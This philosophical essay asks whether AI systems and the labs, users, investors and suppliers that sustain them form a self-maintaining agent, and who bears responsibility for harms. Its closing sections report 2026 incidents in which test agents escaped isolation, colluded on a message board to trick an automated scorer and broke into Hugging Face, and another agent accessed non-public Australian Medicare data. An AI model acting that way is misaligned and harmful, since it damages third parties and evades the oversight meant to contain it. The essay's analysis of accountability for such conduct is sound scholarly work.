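The middle reading identifies who takes part in the mutual support, but not who could survive without whom. Suppose AI systems also took over the suppliers' work and could survive without people, but kept trading with them. As long as the trade helped to maintain both sides, the largest mutually sustaining set would still contain the people, so the middle reading would give the same answer as before. To find out who depends on whom, one has to remove part of the set and see what survives.

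### Testing an AI service

López-Díaz and Gershenson's six-step procedure does this by disturbing components one at a time. For an AI service, the phenomenon might be answering customers' requests to a fixed standard for a year, and the supposed boundary might enclose the eight components. Courts, schools and households would go on a separate list of outside supplies.

The arrow from the weights to the code is the easiest to test. Investigators could make a copy of the service, delete a tool that the agents wrote, and lock the engineers out. In a second copy, they would delete something of similar size that the service does not need, to distinguish the effects of losing the tool from those of disruption in general. If the agents rewrote the tool and the service recovered, this would show that they can maintain their own code. If the service recovered only after the engineers returned, the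 agents' contribution would be much less important.

The weights' effect on users matters more, because the AI systems' place in the whole depends on it. A developer could test this effect by giving a randomly chosen tenth of its customers, with their agreement, an older model for three months and counting how many cancelled. If cancellations barely rose, customers would be staying mainly for other reasons, such as the software around the model or the trouble of switching.

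A rise in cancellations would be evidence of one dependency, but it wouldn't be enough to show closure. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, the evidence is stronger when disturbing an indispensable component harms both the phenomenon and the renewal of the other components. Investigators would therefore also have to check whether the lost revenue reduced payroll and chip orders. A three-month trial on a tenth of the customers is probably too small to show that.

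Investigators would have to rely on unplanned events, such as the loss of a large customer, a failed funding round or a late delivery of chips. Losing one of Anthropic's largest customers, for example, would provide a good test. But such events rarely change one thing at a time. The same bad news might cause investors to withdraw and engineers to resign, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that one group had been supporting the other. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn against "fat-handed" interventions, which disturb more than the component they are meant to test.

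One could study what happens when engineering posts become vacant. The firm would probably fill them, which is evidence that it maintains the posts. But it would hire people whom others had educated, so an accurate closure evidence profile might score the posts high and the engineers' skills low.

Some results would count against the claim that the eight components form a self-maintaining whole. If investors withdrew and the developer carried on at the size its users could pay for, the investors would be dispensable. The models would be a by-product if the developer prospered after withdrawing them. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise say that the complexity of societies and institutions is not evidence of closure, which investigators have to demonstrate at the scale of the whole.

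Nobody can remove all the people to see whether the machines would keep running, but a developer could run a smaller test. It could bar technicians and remote engineers from one data centre for a week, leave AI agents in charge, and record what failed first and whether the agents could repair it. The power company and the chip factories would still be operating, so a successful week would show only that the agents could replace the data centre's staff. Longer trials would test more of the supply chain, because spare parts would run out and the agents would have to get new ones.

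## Whether the closed whole is an agent

Suppose investigators ran these tests and found that the eight components sustain one another, and that the whole would run down if they stopped doing so. The whole would then satisfy individuality, one of the three conditions for minimal agency. To meet the other two, it would need its own standards of success and would have to be the source of its interactions with its environment.

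### From the lab to the market

A lab can fail in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. If it cannot pay its staff, they leave, nobody repairs the hardware or renews the contracts, and the lab ceases to exist. Solvency is therefore a standard that comes from how the lab keeps itself going, much as finding sugar is for a bacterium. It differs from the owners' standard, because shareholders can succeed by closing the lab and selling its chips at a profit.

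The lab's other aims, such as a founding mission or a sales target, are harder to assign. Founders and directors wrote them, but staff keep applying them after those people leave, and the lab has procedures for revising them.

The lab is also the source of much of what it does, because it can change the terms of its dealings with its environment. When a lab runs short of chips, its managers may raise prices or limit each customer's use, and the new terms then hold for months. If a storm cuts off the customers' internet, the lab's dealings with them change just as much, but the lab is not the source of that change.

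However, the lab and its model sustain each other only if users are included, and including them makes the other two conditions harder to meet. When a user cancels a subscription, the user keeps money that the lab would have received. It is hard to find a standard by which this is good or bad for the user and the lab together, except perhaps that the arrangement should continue. But many users wouldn't mind if it ended, as long as a rival offered something similar.

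In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) are more open to treating such combinations as agents. They call a system of people and material parts that interact in a structured way a "social machine", and argue that under certain conditions it is an autonomous agent with goals. They think many popular online platforms qualify. On a video site, for example, the software learns from users' clicks what holds their attention and selects what to show them next. The system as a whole tends to increase viewing time, even if no viewer wants that. It can still count as an agent if the viewers don't share its goal, just as a person can have goals that her brain cells don't share.

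But the company chose the goal, and its engineers could change it from viewing time to subscription renewals without asking viewers. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) argues more generally that whoever sets the rules for such a calculation can steer the group whose data it uses.

Enlarging the system also leaves less environment for it to act on. When a lab raises its prices, it acts on its customers. If the customers are part of the system, the price rise is an internal adjustment, like a change in someone's blood pressure. For the whole system to act, the lab and its users would have to act together on something outside it, such as a regulator. The lab may lobby the regulator and users may write to it, but these are separate acts unless some procedure joins them.

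Once investors and suppliers are included, the members are connected largely through a market. When chips are scarce, their price rises and buyers use fewer of them. This adjustment results from many separate decisions to buy and sell, although it looks like regulation. The market has no board or policy for making decisions of its own. An economist may judge it by how efficiently it allocates chips, but that standard belongs to the economist. Participants also judge a crash differently, since shareholders lose money and those who bet against the shares make it.

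People sometimes act to keep a market going, as when an exchange halts trading during a panic or a central bank lends to failing banks. In both cases, an organization with officers and rules makes the decision, not the market itself.

| Group | Does it sustain itself? | Whose standards does it have? | Is it the source of its dealings with its environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Not without users | Its own solvency, and aims that founders and directors set | Yes, through its managers |
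| Lab with users | Yes | Mainly the lab's | Only through the lab |
| All eight components | Yes | Each member's own | No |

### When the closed unit is not the one that acts

The group that best meets the closure condition therefore does worst on the other two. A bacterium doesn't have this problem because the machinery that repairs the cell and the machinery that moves it lie inside the same membrane and run on the same metabolism. In the AI industry, the parts that sustain the whole need not also direct what it does. A chip factory, for example, helps keep a lab running but has no part in the lab's decisions.

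Someone who thinks agents must be closed can reply that the firm and its engineers already sustain each other in a smaller loop, at least on the loose reading. Bich allows a system to keep its own closure inside a larger one. The agent could then be the firm with its staff, and the AI systems would be equipment it uses. This reply keeps the link between closure and agency but gives up the claim that the agent is the sociotechnical whole. It also conflicts with Montévil and Mossio's preference for the largest set.

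So a system isn't necessarily what acts just because it is the smallest or largest closed system containing the AI. Closure can at most narrow down the candidates. Choosing among them requires looking at how they form aims and carry them out.

### Agency without closure

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit start from aims and actions, and they do not require closure at all. Their 2011 book *Group Agency* sets out conditions that List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI. An intentional agent has:

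- representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are;
- motivational states, which encode its desires or goals;
- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

In List's example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Whether this person meets the conditions for agency does not depend on who feeds them or treats their injuries. List mentions that the book's motivating example of an agent is a robot.

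A company can meet the conditions too. Its accounts and forecasts represent how things are, its budget and targets set its goals, and its managers sign contracts to carry out those goals. List argues that a company can literally be an agent. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations treat states the same way. If they cannot explain the behaviour otherwise, he says, we are provisionally justified in thinking that firms and states really are agents. The justification is provisional because a better theory might explain the behaviour without treating them as agents.

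List does not extend this to every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing. Striking workers do act together, but he thinks the agents are still the individual workers.

A group agent needs a procedure that turns its members' views into a coherent view of its own, and majority voting does not always do this. Suppose three directors agree that their lab should release a model only if it is both safe and profitable.

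| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should the lab release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board voted only on safety and profit and let the decision follow from the results, it would release the model, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List refers to formal results of this kind. The members' views still determine the group's view, but a rational group cannot in general settle each question by looking only at what its members think about that question.

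A market has no such procedure. Chip prices and a chip maker's share price may imply quite different forecasts, and no one has the job of reconciling them.

Companies may not be much different. A social scientist who knew enough about a firm's managers could perhaps explain the firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's approach with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved. If an account of how individuals coordinate their intentions explained everything that firms do, the first step of List's argument would fail. But such an account would have to explain how the board can release a model that most of its directors oppose, and it could hardly do so without describing the board's procedure.

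List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence, with people and rules as their hardware. In his view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social hardware. An AI collective could therefore be an agent even if a firm maintains every part of it. For example, several AI agents might buy stock for a chain of shops. They share a record of what is on the shelves and the goal of never running out, and they place orders to achieve it. When a technician replaces one of their chips, their beliefs and goal stay the same.

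AI systems may even be more separate from people than companies are. A company can do nothing unless some of its members act, because it consists of them. List says that people typically stand only in a causal relation to an AI system. They design it and switch it on, as parents have a causal role in making a child who she is, but the system can then operate with little or no human input. (It still needs a great deal of human maintenance, which his conditions ignore.)

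Not every AI collective would qualify. A hundred copies of a model that answer a hundred unconnected customers are more like the pedestrians. To be one group agent, the buying agents need a way to settle disagreements, for instance when one agent's record shows a full shelf and another's shows an empty one.

List's conditions are easy to meet, which is the main drawback of defining agency without closure. A thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, a setting, and a switch that turns on the heating. If the bend counts as a belief and the setting as a goal, the thermostat is an agent. List says that some limited systems are better viewed as advanced tools, but the three conditions alone do not mark the boundary between tools and agents.

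### Whose aims they are

Barandiaran and his colleagues work in the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. On this view, the buying agents have no goals of their own. The chain of shops set the target, and the agents lose nothing if the shelves stay empty, though the owners lose money.

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as serving an end, whereas an action is defined by the agent itself. They call language models automata because the models carry out complicated operations without supervision but do not define their own identity or norms.

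Bishop and Nasuto (2026) offer some support in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that a physical system computes something only relative to an observer's choices about its boundaries and how to read its states, so computation alone cannot give those states any significance for the system. If they are right, the agents' "belief" about the shelves may just be how the staff interpret some numbers. But their argument concerns consciousness, which List's conditions do not require, and the numbers determine which goods arrive at the shops whether or not anyone reads them.

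Human beings who depend on others are an awkward case for the enactive view. A woman who is paralysed and breathes with a ventilator can still dictate a letter to her lawyer, and nobody doubts that the letter is her doing. Barandiaran and Almendros say that when a nurse does something good for a hospital patient, the patient is not thereby acting, because the nurse is the source. This is true of the nursing, but the woman herself is the source of the letter.

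The example is limited, however, because the woman's cells still build and repair most of their own parts, and closure allows for outside help such as the ventilator. A real counterexample would be someone whose body did none of its own repair. If outside machines gradually took over the upkeep of all her cells while her memory, plans and conversation went on as before, it would be strange to say that at some point she stopped acting and merely carried out operations.

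Barandiaran and Almendros could agree, because they hold that norms can also come from a self-sustaining network of habits. One of them struggles to write correctly because he sees himself as a philosopher. In the same way, the woman's identity could depend on her own activity even if her body no longer did. But this answer weakens the case against AI collectives. If self-sustaining aims are enough, whether the collective's aims sustain themselves matters more than who repairs the chips.

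An outside origin cannot disqualify them either, since parents and teachers give children many of their aims. The difference is in what happens when someone later tries to change those aims. If the owners of the shops told the buying agents to keep the shelves empty, the agents would presumably do that just as readily. An adult daughter whose parent tried to reverse her aims would resist because of everything else she cares about. One could test an AI collective by changing one of its aims from outside and seeing whether its other aims led it to restore the old one. The OpenLife agents would be better subjects for this test than the buying agents because they could rewrite their own policy files. A company would often pass. For example, if a new owner ordered a newspaper to print falsehoods, the editors might well refuse and cite the paper's own code.

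List's conditions may be enough to predict what the buying agents will do, even if the enactive theorists are right that nothing can go well or badly for those agents. A system can pursue a goal competently without closure, although closure bears on whether the system has anything at stake.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

If a single lab or market is too small to be an agent, the economic system behind them may be one. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) define capital as a "historical agential system" that is embedded in society and consists of quantified value and whatever tries to maximize it. They compare capital's ability to produce and maintain its own structure to autopoiesis, and an economic crisis to illness or death.

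In their model, capital consists of small units, like the cents in a currency. Each unit gives whoever controls it some observations and some possible actions, and some actions produce more units. A person, company or nation that controls a set of units *U* is an agent of capital, and its goal is to increase

π = Σₜ Σₓ γᵗ · *r*(*x*, *t*)

Here *r*(*x*, *t*) is the number of new units that unit *x* brings in at time *t*, counted from the present. The sums run over all units in *U* and all future times. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later gains count for less. If γ is 0.9 and time is in years, $100 due next year counts as $90 today.

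An agent can choose its actions by qualitative means, such as a person's ethical values, or by quantitative ones, which Carissimo and Korecki equate with optimization. Software that recommends videos takes in user data, which has a price, and produces attention, which the platform sells. Carissimo and Korecki therefore call AI systems agents of capital, and probably the best that people have made. They say capital is itself artificially intelligent to the extent that its agents work by optimization, because it then processes far more information than any person could and pursues growth as a goal.

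Carissimo and Korecki also think that something like a will of its own arises in capital. Most people want to protect nature and avoid war, yet capital keeps growing by damaging nature and selling weapons. This shows that the system's results can differ from what its members want. But traffic jams, which have no will, also happen although no driver wants them. Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that capital can also grow through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime.

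Their formal model does not settle the matter either, because it assumes agency at the start. It defines an agent as anything that assigns probabilities to actions based on what has happened so far, which includes thermostats. They also admit that their definition of capital refers to itself.

The model also gives each agent the goal of growth, but it doesn't follow that the whole has that goal. Suppose two lenders have each put $50 million into a half-built data centre. If both wait, the builder finishes it and repays them $60 million each. If either pulls out, the builder has to scrap it and recovers only $60 million. A lender who leaves alone gets its $50 million back, and the other gets the remaining $10 million. If both leave, they get $30 million each, so a lender who expects the other to leave does better by leaving too. Both may therefore leave, each sensibly pursuing its own growth,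 and recover $60 million between them instead of $120 million.

A single owner of both loans would have finished the building. This fits Carissimo and Korecki's own remark that the extent of agency can fall when capital is divided among many controllers and rise when it is concentrated. By their account, a large company is a better candidate for agency than the market as a whole.

They propose to study capital's resemblance to life by measuring capital's entropy, roughly the uncertainty about what its units will encounter next. If two units each have two equally likely outcomes, their joint entropy is 2 bits when they are independent but only 1 bit when their outcomes always match. Agents lower the entropy mainly by making units depend on one another, as a company does when it commits its money to one plan. But outcomes can also match without anyone deciding that they should, as when everyone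 sells at once in a panic.

Carissimo and Korecki hold that, so far as optimization drives capital, one cannot attribute intent to the meaning that people find in prices. A price can also mislead as a record of what people want. In a bubble, people want an asset because its price is rising, so the price partly reflects its own effect on them. Prices are therefore a poor basis for saying that a market has beliefs.

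Capital seems to perpetuate itself, since profits pay for investment that brings further profits. Carissimo and Korecki think a fully automated version, run by AI systems without people, is not impossible. Such a system might be closed in a way that today's AI collectives are not. But on their view it would work only by optimization, so it would still lack intent.

### A system with its own purpose

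The legal scholars Sebastian Benthall and Jake Goldenfein also look for purpose in social systems, but they pay more attention to who controls them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems*, they argue that the digital economy has overtaken the idea of agency on which the law relies. According to their abstract, in *Paper session 3* of the 2021 AI and ethics conference AIES, Western law assumes private, autonomous individuals who deal with one another through markets. They argue that organizations now use AI to get past the limits on what any individual can work out, and that this has produced a hierarchy of control that serves mainly shareholder value. They conclude that an AI system will be only as ethical as the purpose of the social system that operates it.

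This puts the purpose in the organization rather than the software, but it does not show that the sociotechnical whole has a purpose of its own. If a platform operates for shareholder value, that purpose belongs primarily to the shareholders and the managers who act for them. Users help achieve it without having adopted it.

Benthall and Goldenfein propose an alternative, the attention cooperative. People would belong to it as members rather than users, and together they would control which data come in and go out. Their aim would be to govern their own information environment, not to get paid for their data. Benthall and Goldenfein think such a cooperative could form and maintain its own purpose.

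This proposal identifies what a lab with its users lacks, though it is not evidence that any existing whole of this kind is an agent. If members could vote on what the software optimizes and replace the people who run it, the cooperative would have a procedure for setting aims and could meet List's conditions. It might also have some closure, because the members' participation would keep it going and its control of their data would give them a reason to stay. Renting servers from a cloud company would make no difference on List's account, and a theorist of closure could treat the servers as an outside constraint, provided the loop between the cooperative and its members sustained itself.

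## What the relocation means for responsibility

Even if AI systems are self-maintaining only as parts of a larger whole, it is far from obvious that the whole is responsible when one of them does damage. Someone harmed by an attention cooperative would know where to send a complaint, but the AI industry as a whole has no single place to send one. People also use the word "responsible" for at least four different relations, and whether the whole is responsible depends on which one they mean.

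### Four kinds of responsibility

Different people or organisations can cause a harm, be answerable for it, be to blame for it and be legally liable for it. Suppose the brakes of a delivery van fail and the van knocks down a cyclist. The driver helped to cause the injury but did nothing wrong. A safety manager has to explain the injury to an inspector. A mechanic who signed off the brakes without looking at them is to blame, and the law makes the delivery firm compensate the cyclist.

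Causation, answerability, blame and legal liability have different conditions. Something can cause an outcome without knowing or intending anything. To be answerable is to owe somebody an explanation. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which asks questions, judges the actor and may impose a punishment. Blame normally requires that someone knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently. Legal liability requires fault under some laws but not others.

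A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person or organization seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, introduce work on self-driving cars in which Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish gaps in blameworthiness, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. Each kind of responsibility has different conditions, so one gap can open without the others. If the mechanic had checked the brakes properly and a part with an undetectable flaw had failed, nobody would be to blame, but the firm would still owe the inspector an explanation and might still owe the cyclist money.

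### From the closed whole to the responsible whole

Labs, users, investors and suppliers together keep AI systems running, but that does not by itself make them responsible for what the systems do. They are responsible in a weak causal sense, since the systems could harm nobody if they all withdrew their support. But a baker who sells bread to a burglar also helps to keep him going, and the baker owes nothing to the household the burglar robs.

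A woman who pays OpenAI $20 a month contributes $240 a year, about one part in 150 million of the revenue the company expects in 2026. She doesn't know what tests it runs and could not stop a test by cancelling her subscription. If she learned that the company was reckless, she might have a duty to stop paying, but that duty would come from what she knew, whether or not the company needed her money.

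The self-maintaining whole includes some of the people whom AI systems harm. If an AI agent deletes a subscriber's files, her payments have helped sustain the agent, so making the whole responsible would make her partly responsible for her own loss. Courts sometimes reduce a victim's compensation because she was careless, for example by not wearing a seat belt, but not because she was a customer.

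No one can hold a market to account, because it has no officers a parliament could summon, no records of its own and no money to pay damages. A court can order each firm in the market to pay, but that makes the individual firms liable, and the court needs a reason beyond the fact that they sustain one another.

The boundary of the whole is also a poor guide to responsibility, because it can take in too many people and still leave out some who should be included. It grows with the period of observation and may in time include schools, but whether a teacher is responsible for a cyberattack can't depend on how long somebody watches the AI industry. The developer of the hobbyist's open-weight model, by contrast, was outside the set that sustained it. If responsibility followed closure, that developer would have none for a dangerous flaw it had left in the weights. Stranger still, the makers of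 a self-sufficient AI would stop being responsible for it once it could maintain itself without them.

Tracing who sustains an AI system still helps prevent harm, because it shows who could withdraw something the system needs. A chip supplier or cloud company may be able to stop a dangerous project that no user could stop. Kudina and van de Poel show how to consider the whole system in this way without shifting responsibility to it. In their example, a government agency uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Whether the result is fair depends on the algorithm, the officials, the agency's rules, the political climate and the chance to appeal. Kudina and van de Poel still hold that people remain the moral agents who make the decisions.

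### Gaps and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for responsibility gaps in 2004. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this fair only if that person has enough control over the machine, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns changes the rules it follows while it is in use, so its maker cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either do without such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can be held responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

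For Matthias, responsibility depends on control, not on closure. A machine might depend on its maker for every spare part and still surprise her, and a machine that maintained itself could in principle be perfectly predictable.

His argument is weaker than it looks because one can predict a kind of harm without predicting the particular case. A man who keeps a vicious dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but he can be to blame if he leaves the gate open. Likewise, a developer that deploys an unpredictable system has chosen to take a risk, even if it cannot control the system afterwards. A gap in blame remains only where nobody had good reason to expect that kind of harm. Even then, someone can still be liable. Employers are liable for harm that their employees do at work even when the employers did nothing wrong, and one traditional reason is that whoever profits from the work should bear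 its risks. This has to mean profit from running the enterprise, since otherwise customers who benefit would be liable too.

The problem of many hands may arise even where there is plenty of control, because that control is divided. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article on public officials, so many of whom contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum and colleagues return to all four in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022) and find that machine learning raises new difficulties for accountability.

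People at an AI company could each make a decision that is reasonable given what they know, and together leave a system with no safety check. For example, one team might remove a check because it slows down the tests and another team is due to add a better one. The second team postpones that work because the old check is still listed as active. A manager then approves the next test because both teams have reported no problems.

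Thompson rejected blaming a whole collective, such as a company or an industry, and also rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because both obscure what particular people did. He preferred to judge each official by what that official contributed, knew and could have done, so holding a high post is not enough for blame. But someone applying this standard might find little to blame in the three decisions about the safety check, so something else is needed.

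### Supervisors, companies and supply chains

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2018 that talk of responsibility gaps overstates how independent machines are. He accepted that self-driving cars and military robots are limited agents, since they pursue goals and adjust to their surroundings, but argued that they act in collaboration with the people who start them, supervise them and can stop them. He compared this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child may do most of the work, but the adult is responsible.

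Nyholm would ask who is supervising the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, and who understands in general how it works. On this view, responsibility goes with control, in the sense of authority over the collaboration. This fits a lab that runs agents on its own computers better than it fits a woman using a chatbot at home, who can switch it off but knows little about it. It also fits poorly when many agents work faster than anyone can watch. Someone with no realistic chance to intervene is hardly supervising, though whoever set up the work that way may be to blame for it.

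Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to deal with the safety check. In *Group Agency* they hold that a group agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge those options, and can control which it chooses. A company with working procedures can meet these conditions even if no single employee does. They warn that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organize themselves so that nobody was to blame for harms their organization foreseeably caused.

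In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* put to sea with its bow doors open and sank, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed. On List and Pettit's view, the company could be to blame for lacking a reliable way to check the doors, without its passengers sharing the blame. Responsibility here lies with whatever has control and can make decisions, which rules out a market.

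List has since suggested that AI systems might become fit to bear responsibility. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if a person or company had agreed in advance to accept liability. That arrangement avoids the gap in liability, but it can't make that person or company blameworthy for something they couldn't have foreseen.

Many AI products involve more than one company. A hospital may buy a triage program from a small firm, which rents a language model from a developer, which rents computers from a cloud company. In a 2023 study of such chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh found that no single organization controls the product, and that each can usually see only the companies close to it, a limit they called the "accountability horizon". The hospital may not know which model the program uses, and the developer may not know that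 a hospital uses its model.

Their solution is to assign each company in the chain duties according to what it contributes, what it can know and whom it can influence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also proposes dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm, while still holding the regulated business that uses the AI responsible. It adds that a risk may arise only when several companies' products are combined. Inspecting each product separately might then find nothing wrong, so somebody must be responsible for testing them together.

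This position has the most in common with the argument about closure, because both start by mapping who depends on whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to document these relationships. But a company far up the chain may matter greatly to closure and bear almost no blame, as with a power company that supplies a data centre without knowing what runs there.

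### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the test environment to be isolated. Agents got out, however, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

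For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board from 7 to 13 July to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, they most often explained this as a way to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

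OpenAI's report also shows who could have stopped the agents, and when:

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an earlier run of the same tests. The staff on call advised that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, to ask as a customer whether its own data were affected. |
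| 19 July | A new alert led staff to investigate the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, told Hugging Face and began to contain them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model. |

The agents caused the damage most directly. OpenAI also caused it by running the tests, and previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software contributed. Hugging Face, the victim, was itself one of OpenAI's suppliers, so it is arguably part of the sociotechnical whole. If that whole were responsible for the attack, Hugging Face might well share the responsibility.

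The group of agents is a better candidate for agency than the whole. The agents shared an aim and tools, and worked out a way to settle conflicts between their actions. One agent directed much of the research into cheating, and others volunteered or agreed to end their own runs to gather information for the rest. By List's conditions, the group comes close to being a group agent. But to bear responsibility, it would also have to be able to judge whether its options were right or wrong. The agents took account of a rule when they worried that the scorer would disqualify them, but this doesn't show that they saw any reason for the rule beyond its effect on their score. Nobody could have held the group to account afterwards, because it owned nothing and OpenAI had shut it down.

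Matthias's argument would count against blaming OpenAI if nobody could have expected agents to behave this way. But an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the alert of 27 June pointed to similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more cautiously that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

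Part of the explanation is a problem of many hands inside a single company. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize in early July that the message board existed or what it meant, although other staff had seen it. This may partly excuse those leaders, but it is a much weaker excuse for the company, which could have arranged for such reports to reach them. The company is also responsible by Nyholm's standard, because it started the tests, set their aims and could stop them.

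OpenAI also answered for the attack, but largely on terms it chose. It published a detailed report and gave outsiders about 1,300 transcripts. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to examining the agents' behaviour. It excluded how well the safeguards and the company's own investigation had worked, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of both.

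The legal consequences are less clear. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to the article, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A lack of malice would usually matter much more to a criminal charge than to a claim that OpenAI was negligent.

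### The Medicare portal

While reviewing its records after that attack, OpenAI discovered that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The company had asked this agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent got into a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

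Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company waited until 10 September to email an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI had sent it. Both the company and the government were slow to pass on the information.

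Unlike the outside researchers, the parliamentary committee that questioned OpenAI on 6 October could look beyond the agents' behaviour. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, began by apologising. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said staff chose the inbox they did because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties". He conceded that neither the delay nor the choice of inbox was good enough.

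Kwon blamed the company's judgement rather than the agent, and did not suggest that OpenAI's users or investors should share the blame. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a serious weakness in any system of accountability, because a forum can't question a company about an incident that only the company knows of. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and many of them may have had no reason to ask before then.

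No court has tested whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported calls for a prosecution. But according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution might well fail. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorized access to data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorized. OpenAI's staff seem to have done neither, and the agent is not a legal person.

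The Australian government wants to close this gap. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review his government ordered in September, though Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review's findings remain unpublished. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese promised compulsory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose large penalties, in a bill he plans to introduce in 2027. Officials will also consider making it an offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system.

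Australia already has an offence of this kind for bribery. If someone working for a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew. A similar offence for AI would focus on the precautions a company took, which people can examine, rather than on what an AI system intended. Much would depend on what counted as adequate, because a company that could satisfy the law with a written policy would have little reason to monitor its agents.

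### Liability by role in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, assigns duties by role. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses a system in its work. Importers and distributors have their own, lighter duties. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act, and investors as such have no role in it.

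The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's 2026 revenue matches its forecast, its maximum fine in 2027 would be a little over $1 billion. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, do not apply yet.

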